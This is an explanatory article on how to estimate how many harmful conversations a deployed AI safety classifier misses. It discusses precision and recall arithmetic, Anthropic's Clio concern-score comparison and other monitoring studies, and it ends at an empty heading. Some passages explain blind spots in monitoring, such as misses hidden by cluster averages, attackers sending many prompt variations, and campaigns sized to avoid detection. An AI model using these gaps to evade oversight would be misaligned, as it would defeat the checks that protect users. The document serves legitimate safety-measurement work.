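# Estimating how many harmful conversations a deployed safety classifier misses

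## What recall means for a safety classifier in use

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that check the traffic between users and the assistant for harmful or worrying content. A classifier typically gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold set by the company. Depending on the company and the harm, the system may then block the reply, pass the conversation to a human reviewer, or count the flag against the account. The classifier misses a harmful conversation when it doesn't flag it. In a post about users in distress, OpenAI acknowledged such misses in ChatGPT and attributed most of them to a classifier underestimating how severe the content was.

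Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. Medical statisticians call it sensitivity. It is hard to measure because calculating it requires a count of the harmful conversations the classifier missed.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Every conversation falls into one of four groups. A flagged harmful conversation is a true positive (TP), and a flagged harmless one is a false positive (FP). An unflagged harmless conversation is a true negative (TN), and an unflagged harmful one is a false negative (FN), or a miss.

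Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 2,000 of them are truly harmful. The classifier flags 3,000 conversations, and 1,200 of those flags are correct. It therefore misses 800 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1,800 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,200 (TP) | 800 (FN) | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 1,800 (FP) | 996,200 (TN) | 998,000 |
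| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful conversations with a flag | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful conversations without a flag | FN / (TP + FN) | 40% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% |
| Prevalence | Share of all conversations that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 0.2% |
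| Flag rate | Share of all conversations with a flag | (TP + FP) / all | 0.3% |
| False omission rate | Share of unflagged conversations that are harmful | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.08% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 99.7% |

The classifier's high accuracy means almost nothing here, because all but 2,000 of the conversations are harmless. A classifier that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate, at 99.8%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) describe a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments. A European Union law requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that the word should mean precision and recall. The EU's reporting template now lists both alongside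 accuracy (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026, *Accounting for Trust and Safety*).

The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse. The miss rate is the 800 missed conversations divided by the 2,000 harmful ones, or 40%. The false omission rate is the same 800 divided by the 997,000 unflagged conversations, or 0.08%. Wei and colleagues call the false omission rate the "false negative rate", a name many textbooks reserve for the miss rate. A company could therefore truthfully publish a false negative rate of 0.08% for a classifier that misses 40% of harmful conversations.

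Recall also means little without the flag rate or the precision, since a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but adds false alarms, and each further gain in recall adds more of them. On Nigerian Twitter, *NaijaHate* (2024) found that moderators would have to review 1% of posts to find 60% of the hate speech, and 10% of posts to find 76%. When harm is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. The classifier in the example wrongly flags fewer than one in 500 harmless conversations, yet most of its flags are wrong because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones.

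### What a review of the flags leaves open

Suppose the company's reviewers check all 3,000 flagged conversations without error and find that 1,200 were flagged correctly. The company then knows the classifier's precision (40%) and flag rate (0.3%), but it still knows nothing about the 997,000 unflagged conversations. The classifier could have missed 800 harmful ones, as in the example, or 80, or 8,000.

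| Misses among the unflagged | Recall | False omission rate | Accuracy | What reviewers of flags find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 94% | 0.008% | 99.8% | 1,200 correct out of 3,000 |
| 800 | 60% | 0.08% | 99.7% | 1,200 correct out of 3,000 |
| 8,000 | 13% | 0.8% | 99.0% | 1,200 correct out of 3,000 |

The last column is the same in every row, so an excellent classifier and a very poor one produce identical review records. Reviewing the flagged conversations again, or with better reviewers, would not distinguish the two classifiers.

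A little algebra locates the gap. Correct flags make up a share of all traffic equal to precision times flag rate, so

recall = (precision × flag rate) / prevalence.

In the example that is 0.4 × 0.003 / 0.002, or 60%. Review of the flags supplies both terms on top and leaves out the one underneath. Prevalence is itself a sum of two parts, the harm among the flagged and the harm among the unflagged:

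prevalence = precision × flag rate + false omission rate × (1 − flag rate).

The number of harmful conversations a classifier misses is its false omission rate, which is unknown, multiplied by the number of unflagged conversations, which make up nearly all traffic. A small rise in that rate therefore adds many misses. If it goes from about one in 12,500 unflagged conversations to about one in 125, recall falls from 94% to 13%.

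Agarwal and colleagues write of social media, "Recall cannot be measured without finding violations among items left up." They connect this to selective verification, a statistical problem that Begg and Greenes described in 1983. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose screening test came back positive, the patients with a confirmed diagnosis are a poor guide to everyone else. Safety review has the same problem. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of review queues on a large platform, describes validating a classifier by sending reviewers a sample of the content it flagged. This can measure precision well but not recall, because the sample includes none of the violations the classifier missed.

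Raw counts of flags are no substitute for recall. If flags double from one month to the next, harm may have doubled, or the company may have lowered its threshold or widened its rules.

### Why the labels are missing

Reading a sample of the unflagged conversations can reveal misses, but there are several obstacles, and the hardest to overcome is that harmful conversations are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also notes that when events are this rare, small differences in method can change the reported numbers substantially. In the worked example, a reviewer drawing unflagged conversations at random would find about one miss in every 1,250, so a usable estimate requires a very large sample. A small sample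 may contain no harmful conversations, in which case recall is zero divided by zero. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a test of therapy chatbots, recall for improper medical advice was undefined because none of the chatbots gave any in the 116 dialogues.

Reading at that scale is expensive and unpleasant. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude, gives reasons not to rely on human readers, including the repetitive work, the distressing content and the volume of millions of messages a day.

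Privacy rules further limit what a company can review, and they restrict unflagged conversations more than flagged ones. Microsoft lets its human reviewers see customers' prompts and the replies from the models it hosts only when its monitoring system has flagged the material or when it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. Customers approved for modified monitoring are exempt from human review. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which set terms for business customers of its most capable models from June 2026, says that employees cannot read retained conversations by default, and gives a flag from the automated systems as an example of what allows review. Those terms required Anthropic to keep the data for 30 days, but the company dropped that requirement under pressure from business customers less than three months after launch, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic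 Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company will not keep prompts or replies after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. These protections are good for users, but they also prevent companies from going back to look for misses in part of their traffic.

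The restriction can also affect the classifier's training. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a help page for consumers, says the company may use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models. That is sensible, but if a classifier were trained mainly on its own past flags, its training data would include few examples of the harmful conversations it had missed.

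Even a reviewer with full access does not always label a conversation reliably. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were judging the quality of replies in difficult cases, so agreement about whether a conversation is harmful could be higher or lower. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for prompts and responses, reports that a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels in the test data. Even rare disagreements can greatly change a recall estimate because there are so many unflagged conversations. If two reviewers differed on just one in a thousand of them, they would differ on about 1,000 conversations, more than all 800 misses in the example.

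### Three choices that fix the number

The example so far assumes that 2,000 conversations are "truly harmful". Recall is undefined until someone decides what that means by choosing the unit to count, the policy to apply and how to treat refused requests.

Recall depends on whether it is counted by message or by conversation. If a user sends 40 messages in one conversation, four of them harmful, and the classifier flags one of the four, recall by message is 25% for that conversation, but the conversation as a whole counts as caught. Prevalence also depends on the unit. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

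Some harm exists only at the level of an account or a group of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used Claude to generate search-engine keywords. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a count of missed conversations would have been zero even if the whole network went undetected. Anthropic also gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations on one prompt in the hope that one gets through. OpenAI makes a similar point about long, complex tasks, and says that its existing safety checks for customers with zero retention are applied to each interaction separately. For that traffic, high recall per interaction would be weak evidence that the checks catch harm spread over many interactions.

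Recall depends just as much on the policy. "Harmful" may mean illegal, against the company's terms, or worrying enough that a person should look, and each definition covers a different set of conversations. Suppose the company in the example widens its rules so that 1,000 borderline conversations that used to count as harmless now count as harmful, and the classifier had already flagged 100 of them. Recall drops from 60% to 43% (1,300 out of 3,000), although the classifier has not changed and its precision has risen from 40% to 43%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tie every error count to a frozen version of the policy and to traffic from a single policy area, language, market, product, model version and period. This makes the number well defined, but the policy may still be wrong, and any harm it overlooks will not be counted as a miss.

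The remaining choice is whether to count it as a miss when the assistant refuses a harmful request and the classifier doesn't flag the exchange. It could be a miss because the user made a harmful request and nobody at the company will learn of it, or not a miss because nothing harmful happened. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on safety classification, settled on a labelling rule that counts an exchange as safe if the query was benign or the assistant refused. Tamkin and colleagues note that a classifier's false negative need not mean that the user obtained a harmful answer, since the assistant may have refused.

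The two readings can give very different figures for the same classifier. Suppose the assistant refused 1,500 of the 2,000 harmful requests in the example, and the classifier flagged 1,000 of the refused requests and 200 of the 500 answered ones. Recall is 60% over all harmful requests and 40% over the answered ones. The 300 answered, unflagged requests are end-to-end failures if no other safeguard stepped in, and for many purposes these misses matter most. A company looking for persistent bad actors would still want to know about the 500 refused requests that the classifier didn't flag.

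Conversations about distress don't fit this scheme well. A user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has broken no rule, and the danger may lie in an assistant's reply to an innocent message. OpenAI therefore estimates separately how often users show such signs and how often the model's responses fall short. Recall over conversations where users show these signs would be a different quantity from recall over conversations where responses fall short, and a single figure for "self-harm conversations" could mean either.

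### Recall on a benchmark

Developers usually have a recall figure from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labeled texts. Even if that figure is accurate for the benchmark, recall in live traffic may differ, because recall is an average over kinds of harm and the two seldom have the same mix. In *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety service on fraud, gambling and similar harms, recall was 93.6% on overt cases and 88.2% on subtle ones, and it was lower on conversations (87.7%) than on single messages (92.7%). Those gaps are modest, but the drop can be severe when the live material differs more from the test material. For example, one classifier in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training set and 0.448 on the competition's test data, which did not.

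A classifier benchmark can also understate recall if it is made up of hard cases. OpenAI built its mental health evaluations around cases that its models were getting wrong, and cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic. That warning concerns the assistant's replies, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers.

Precision carries over from a test set to live traffic even less well. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, the classifier from the example would flag 600 of the harmful texts and about two of the harmless ones, for a precision above 99%. In live traffic, its precision is 40%.

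Traffic also changes after launch, as users find new topics and phrasings. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until true labels arrive, which typically doesn't happen in real time in production.

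## Comparing a model's concern ratings with classifier flags

A company that can't have people read its unflagged conversations can have a language model rate how concerning they are instead. If the model rates a random sample of all conversations, flagged and unflagged, analysts can look for topics where the ratings are high but the classifier rarely flags anything. The approach dates to Anthropic's December 2024 paper on Clio, which the company built largely to learn what people use Claude for. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers.

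### How Clio produces the two numbers

Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, dating from 31 October to 13 November 2024. They sampled whole conversations, so a long one was no more likely to be included than a short one. The sample excluded business customers.

A Claude model read each conversation and summarized the user's overall request in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. It also gave the conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, based on the transcript rather than the summary. The prompt explained the scale with an example for each level.

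| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not concerning | A friendly chat about books or films |
| 2 | Slightly concerning, probably harmless | A heated but civil political debate |
| 3 | Moderately concerning, may deserve a closer look | A controversial topic that could escalate |
| 4 | Very concerning, probably needs review | Possible self-harm or harmful ideation |
| 5 | Extremely concerning, needs immediate review | Explicit threats of violence, or illegal activities |

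The paper is inconsistent about which model gave the scores. The main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the appendix lists Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, for this part of Clio. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to know which was used, since the two may well rate conversations differently.

Clio then groups the conversations by their summaries. An embedding model converts each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the standard k-means algorithm gathers neighbouring summaries into clusters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then names the cluster. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because knowing it could help an abuser work out how small a campaign must be to avoid forming its own cluster.

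Tamkin and colleagues plotted each cluster's mean concern score against the classifiers' flag rate. Clusters with high concern but few flags may contain misses, while those with low concern but many flags may contain false alarms. Running the process on 100,000 conversations is estimated to cost about $49, and this low cost explains much of its appeal over human review.

### What the comparison turned up

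Across clusters, the mean concern rating and the flag rate had a Pearson correlation of 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean the clusters lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean there is no linear relationship. Clusters with higher concern ratings therefore generally had higher flag rates, and Tamkin and colleagues focused on the clusters where the two measures diverged.

Some of those looked like misses. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's usage policy prohibits. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained" fictional roleplay with sensitive themes.

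Other disagreements pointed to false alarms. The classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and the policy bans tracking people. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and harmless programming questions about security and networking.

The method is most useful when it identifies a kind of content that the classifiers handle badly, as it did with translations. Engineers can then add translated examples to the training data without knowing the classifiers' recall.

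Clio also exposed abuse that was not visible in any single conversation, including the search-engine spam network described above. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit roleplay. In a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* describes Clio as "bottom-up" because it groups conversations without a predefined target, unlike the "top-down" tools that Anthropic already had for spam, such as keyword lists and trained classifiers.

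The spammers stood out because their cluster was large and many accounts were making near-identical requests. Staff then confirmed the abuse by investigating the accounts. Comparing concern ratings with flags, by conversation or by cluster, would not have led to these discoveries. A request for search keywords deserves a concern score of 1 and no flag, so the two signals agree.

### How closely the ratings matched human judgement

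The comparison depends on the concern score. To test the score, Tamkin and colleagues had people rate 200 conversations on the same question. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and the model's, which measures how similarly the two rank the conversations, was 0.84.

That figure is high, but the choice of conversations limits what it can show about misses. Half of the 200 conversations were a random sample of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged the last turn of each conversation in the other half as potentially harmful, so any harmful conversation the tools missed had to be among the 100 random ones.

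The random sample of 100 unflagged conversations probably contained very few misses. In the worked example, 0.08% of unflagged conversations are harmful, so a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.08 misses and have about an 8% chance of containing any. Even if 1% of unflagged conversations were harmful, the expected number would be only one. We can therefore learn a lot from the test about how the model rates ordinary and flagged conversations, but almost nothing about how it rates the harmful ones that the classifiers missed.

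Mixing two such different groups also makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose that people and the model both gave all 100 random conversations a 1 and spread the 100 flagged ones evenly over scores 2 to 5, but that their ratings within the flagged group were unrelated. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.86, because both rated every flagged conversation above every random one. The real ratings surely agreed better than that within the flagged group and separated the two groups less cleanly. But a correlation of 0.84 on this mixture doesn't show whether the model can grade harm finely or can only tell flagged conversations from everyday ones.

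Tamkin and colleagues chose a rank correlation because they use the scores only to compare conversations with one another, and it is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Estimating recall also requires a cutoff that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, and a rank correlation doesn't test any cutoff. If the model had scored every conversation one point lower than the human raters did, the rank correlation would have been perfect.

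Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, and many of those were borderline. In a test on synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% of ordinary conversations to the right category but only 84% of concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues suspect this is partly because Claude was evasive about concerning material.

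### Why the gap is not recall

The 31% flag rate for unconstrained roleplay can be read as 31% recall only if every conversation in the cluster broke Anthropic's rules. But the cluster's title describes what users asked for, and roleplay on sensitive themes may be permitted, depending on what was written. Claude may also have refused some of the requests.

Suppose the cluster has 1,000 conversations and the classifiers flagged 310 of them. The classifiers' recall depends on how many of the conversations violated the policy and how many of the flags were correct, but Tamkin and colleagues don't give either number.

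| Assumption | Violations | Correct flags | Misses | Recall in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation is a violation | 1,000 | 310 | 690 | 31% |
| 350 are violations and every flag is right | 350 | 310 | 40 | 89% |
| 500 are violations and 200 flags are right | 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% |

All three rows fit the published figure equally well. The formula for recall given earlier applies within a cluster too:

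recall in the cluster = flag rate × (precision / prevalence), with all three measured in the cluster.

Recall therefore equals the flag rate when precision equals prevalence. This happens if every conversation is a violation, because precision and prevalence are then both 100%. It also happens if the flags fall at random on violations and permitted conversations. If the classifiers do better than chance within the cluster, precision is higher than prevalence, and recall is higher than the 31% flag rate. But better-than-chance performance is an assumption too. It would fail if, for example, the classifiers flagged permitted fiction for its lurid vocabulary and missed real violations that used milder words.

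The concern score can't supply the missing number of violations, because concern and violation are different things. A user who talks about suicide may deserve a 4 without having broken any rule, so a classifier for policy violations would be right not to flag the conversation. Someone reselling access to Claude breaks the rules in conversations that all deserve a 1. The score's meaning is also somewhat ambiguous. The paper describes it as running from least to most likely to show concerning behaviour, but the model is prompted to rate how concerning the conversation is. A cluster of certain but minor violations could therefore have the same mean score as a cluster of doubtful but serious ones.

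A flag rate is a percentage and a concern score is an average on a five-point scale, so one can't be subtracted from the other. A cluster can therefore stand out only in comparison with other clusters. If the classifiers missed half of the harm in every cluster, no cluster would look unusual.

The correlation has the same limitation, because a high correlation is compatible with any level of recall above zero. If Anthropic raised its classifiers' thresholds so that correct and incorrect flags both halved in every cluster, recall would halve too, say from 60% to 30%. The correlation would still be 0.71, because r doesn't change when every cluster's flag rate is multiplied by the same positive number.

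A correlation between group averages can also mislead about individual cases within the groups. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) gives an example from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Users were more likely to turn hostile just after an assistant had apologised. Yet the models that apologised most received less hostility than the others (r = −0.47), probably because better-trained models apologise more and also attract calmer users. Nothing suggests a similar reversal in Clio's data, but the correlation across clusters (r = 0.71) doesn't measure how often the ratings and flags agreed about individual conversations.

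#### Misses that leave no gap

If the rating model and the classifiers both miss a harmful conversation, it has a low score and no flag, so it looks the same as a harmless one. Estimating how many harmful conversations both miss requires an assumption about how their errors are related, usually conditional independence, and the scatter plot can't show whether that assumption holds.

Averaging can hide misses even when the rating model scores them correctly. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 programming conversations includes 50 requests for help with malicious software. The model gives each of the 50 a score of 5 and everything else a 1, while the classifiers flag none of them. The mean concern score is 1.002. On the plot, the cluster would look harmless and have a flag rate of zero, so an analyst would overlook all 50 misses.

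Such a cluster wouldn't appear in the published figure, which leaves out clusters with a mean concern score below 1.75. Tamkin and colleagues did this to keep the plot legible, and they can still examine the omitted clusters themselves. But a cluster would be left out even if the model gave 18% of its conversations the top score and the rest the lowest, for a mean of 1.72. Most of Claude's traffic is ordinary work such as coding and writing, so even a low rate of missed harm in clusters of that work could add up to many conversations.

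#### Gaps without misses

A gap can also come from a mistake by the rating model. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. They marked 3% to 90% of the harmless conversations as harmful, depending on the configuration. Among well-known models, the rate was 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4.

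Error rates are presumably lower on everyday traffic than on companion chats, which are emotionally charged and hard to judge. But a judge that wrongly marked 1% of the 998,000 harmless conversations in the worked example would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, five times the number of harmful conversations. If the errors were concentrated in a few sensitive topics, as seems likely, those topics would form clusters with high concern ratings and few flags, even though the classifiers were right not to flag the conversations.

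#### What Tamkin and colleagues claimed

None of this contradicts the paper, which never presents the gap as an estimate of recall. Tamkin and colleagues say they treat the concern score as the ground truth for this analysis, and they call the clusters that stand out "possible" false negatives. They regard Clio's results as leads for further investigation, and Anthropic takes no automated action based on clusters alone. They say Clio can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also note that Anthropic runs other classifiers that were not part of the comparison, so those may have caught conversations that the compared classifiers missed.

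Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations related to US politics, Clio clustered them, and members of Anthropic's safety team looked through the clusters for signs of abuse. When something looked wrong, they ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts if necessary. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaigning work, which Anthropic's rules forbid. The team confirmed violations by reading conversations, but the classifier comparison includes no count of violations confirmed this way.

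### Later studies that rate real conversations

Researchers have since used more capable models to rate much larger samples. Their checks on the ratings differ considerably, mainly in whether anyone looked at the conversations that the model didn't rate as concerning.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They estimated how often a conversation could "disempower" a user, for example by confirming a delusion or making the user's moral decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

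The 0.076% is an estimate of prevalence, which the recall formula requires and a review of flags does not provide. But at such a low rate, even infrequent rating errors can distort the estimate. If Opus wrongly gave the severe rating to one conversation in 2,000, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels and found more than 95% of them within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so the result depends heavily on how many severe cases the evaluation set contained. Their check of the screener is more relevant here because it measured recall, though of the screener rather than of a safety classifier. The screener kept almost 90% of conversations with moderate or severe signs of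 disempowerment or of related risk factors such as vulnerability. It also deliberately removed users with malicious intent, so the results can't be used to detect missed misuse.

Conversation length can distort such comparisons as well. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes model-based classifiers that look for emotional cues in real ChatGPT conversations. For most of the analysis, a single positive message or exchange was enough to count the whole conversation as positive. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a harmless conversation of 10 messages would have a 10% chance of being counted as positive, and one of 100 messages a 63% chance. The paper proposes a correction but reports mostly uncorrected results. If a safety classifier worked in the same way while a judge rated whole conversations, clusters of long roleplay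 would get extra flags just because of their length, which might hide a real gap between the judge's ratings and the classifier's flags.

#### Two signals that measure different things

The study by Zeng and colleagues is closer to Clio's design because it compares two detectors on the same traffic. They examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of conversations in which users try out and compare chatbots. One detector was a list of text patterns for insults, threats and attempts to override the assistant's instructions. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose results come with the dataset.

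The pattern list and the moderation classifier barely agreed. The pattern list caught 19.7% of the 16,484 user messages that the classifier marked as harassment or hate. Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 means two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

The gap between the pattern list and the moderation classifier mostly reflected a difference in definitions. The pattern list appeared to have missed about 13,200 hostile messages. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of 223 of these with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, and only 8.1% were directed at the assistant. At that rate, only about 1,100 of the 13,200 would be real misses. Most of the rest of the sample were requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes, which the pattern list was never designed to find. The moderation classifier had little chance of catching jailbreak attempts, which often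 contain no toxic words.

Zeng and colleagues also checked messages that neither detector had flagged, a step the Clio comparison lacks. One of the researchers read 29 of them and found four missed cases, or 13.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. If those 29 were typical of all unflagged messages, even the low end of the interval would mean about 78,000 missed messages, more than the roughly 74,000 that at least one detector flagged. A sample of 29 is far too small to support that conclusion, and Zeng and colleagues say that recall is not well estimated. The result does show that the cases two signals both miss can matter more than the cases on which they disagree.

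*Beyond Simulations* (2026) also compares a judge with a deployed safety classifier, for conversations about suicide and self-injury on a mental health service. It compares their results for each conversation, which avoids the problem of cluster averages. The judge rated each conversation four times. For one batch of data, psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge had marked at least once and the classifier had not. Clinicians also reviewed a random sample, chosen regardless of whether the judge or the classifier had marked the conversations.

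#### Reading what the model passed over

Two other studies systematically checked a model's rejections, though neither concerned a deployed AI assistant. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 searched an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations for those about mental health. Three clinicians then reviewed every conversation the model had marked relevant or borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. If the clinicians judged more than 5% of the rejected conversations relevant, the researchers planned to study the errors, write broader instructions and have a model search the remaining rejections again.

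The hidden controls are a sensible safeguard, because reviewers who know that a model rejected a conversation may be inclined to agree. The 5% rule can still allow many misses. If a model rejected 4,000 conversations and 4% of them were relevant, the search would count as complete despite missing 160 relevant conversations. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many relevant conversations the model found.

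The same caution applies to *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a study of discussions between software developers. A language model labelled the discussions as toxic or not, and a second system, the validator, flagged labels likely to be wrong. Reviewers then read 5,000 discussions whose labels the validator had not flagged and found 11 errors. Seven were harmless discussions labelled toxic. The other four were toxic discussions that both systems had missed, out of the 4,800 labelled harmless.

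Four misses in 4,800 is a false omission rate of about 0.08%, the same as in the worked example. The paper's conclusion that the validator misses very few toxic conversations is fair in absolute terms, but toxicity on GitHub is so rare that recall could still be low. The rate is also based on only four misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.2%, and the estimated number of misses has the same ninefold range.

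## Finding misses through targeted search, user reports and planted examples

A company can find misses by searching where harm is likely or by following up complaints from outside, both of which take less reading than a random sample. It can also plant harmful conversations in its own traffic and count how many the classifier flags.

### Searching where harm is likely

OpenAI used targeted search to select training data for the moderation classifier it offers to developers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose texts from live traffic for people to label. Random sampling would have wasted most of the labeling effort, because only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

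The team drew a large random batch of traffic, masked personal information and ran the latest version of the classifier on it. They then picked texts for people to label: some at random from the whole batch, some at random from those that scored above a threshold, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They also rebalanced the picks so that common types of traffic didn't crowd out rare ones. After people labelled the texts, the team retrained the classifier and used the new version to search the next batch, a cycle known as active learning.

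To measure the gain, Markov and colleagues ran the cycle three times with active learning and three times with purely random picks. Both runs started from the same 6,000 labelled public texts. In each round, the current classifier scored 500,000 texts from live traffic, and the team labelled about 2,000 of these and added the labelled texts to the training data.

| Category | Share of random picks | Share of active-learning picks | Expected number in 2,000 picks (random / active) |
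|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 / 198 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 / 128 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 / 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | fewer than 1 / 13 |

About 40% of the active-learning picks contained some kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The team also trained a classifier on each set and tested both on a separate sample of live traffic. The one trained on the active-learning picks improved more in every category.

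This search relies on the classifier's own scores, so a harmful text that scores close to zero can enter the selection only through the random picks, which find very few harmful texts. Markov and colleagues report that the classifier handled misspellings and disguised words poorly. Only about 5% of its training texts were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it in those languages. Harmful texts of these kinds may well get low scores, and the search would then rarely find them.

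#### Why the finds don't give recall

Suppose the company in the worked example reads 2,000 unflagged conversations that scored just below the threshold and finds 200 misses. The classifier missed at least those 200, so its recall is at most 86% (1,200 out of 1,400). If the company treated the 2,000 as typical of all unflagged conversations, it would estimate nearly 100,000 misses and a recall of about 1%. The true recall in the example is 60%, which the company could not estimate from the 200 misses alone.

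The company could make a better estimate if it knew each conversation's chance of selection. If the 2,000 were a random third of all the conversations just below the threshold, each miss found would represent three, giving an estimate of 600 misses in that group. The company would still need a random sample of the other 991,000 unflagged conversations, however low their scores. Markov and colleagues kept some random picks in every batch, but they also rebalanced the selection and changed the mix of methods over time. Anyone estimating recall from their labels would need a record of how likely each text was to be picked. The team didn't need that record for its own purpose, which was collecting training data.

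They do mention an estimate of recall, but it is for the human labellers rather than the classifier. To check the labels in a category, auditors reread ten texts that the labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The second group can reveal undesired texts that the labellers overlooked, but only if the classifier scored them above 50%.

#### What has changed since

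Language models can now do much of the searching, including reading whole conversations or grouping them by topic, as Clio does. This helps find harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT notice risk from subtle or changing cues over time. The updates concern the assistant's replies, but a search that scores one text at a time can also miss such conversations.

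Language models also change what reviewers see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company uses them to remove some content from its review queues when they are highly confident that it breaks no rule. This lets reviewers spend more time on likely violations, but they lose the chance to catch any violation that a model wrongly clears.

### Reports from users and outsiders

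People who report harmful content don't know how the classifier scored it, so they can expose misses that a search based on scores would skip. On social networks, user reports are a major source of review work. *QUEST* describes a Facebook system in which both user reports and classifier flags create review jobs. Kantor (2020) says in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook users report millions of pieces of content every week.

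Kantor also explains why Facebook can't rely on reports alone. People with less digital experience may not know they can report a post, and others report things they merely dislike, such as posts from fans of a rival sports team.

Reports are likely to be much rarer for AI assistants because most conversations have only one human participant. Someone who gets help with malicious software has no reason to report the conversation, and a person in crisis may not see anything wrong with the assistant's replies. Other people usually learn of a harmful conversation only after it has had consequences, if at all.

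#### Cases from 2025 and 2026

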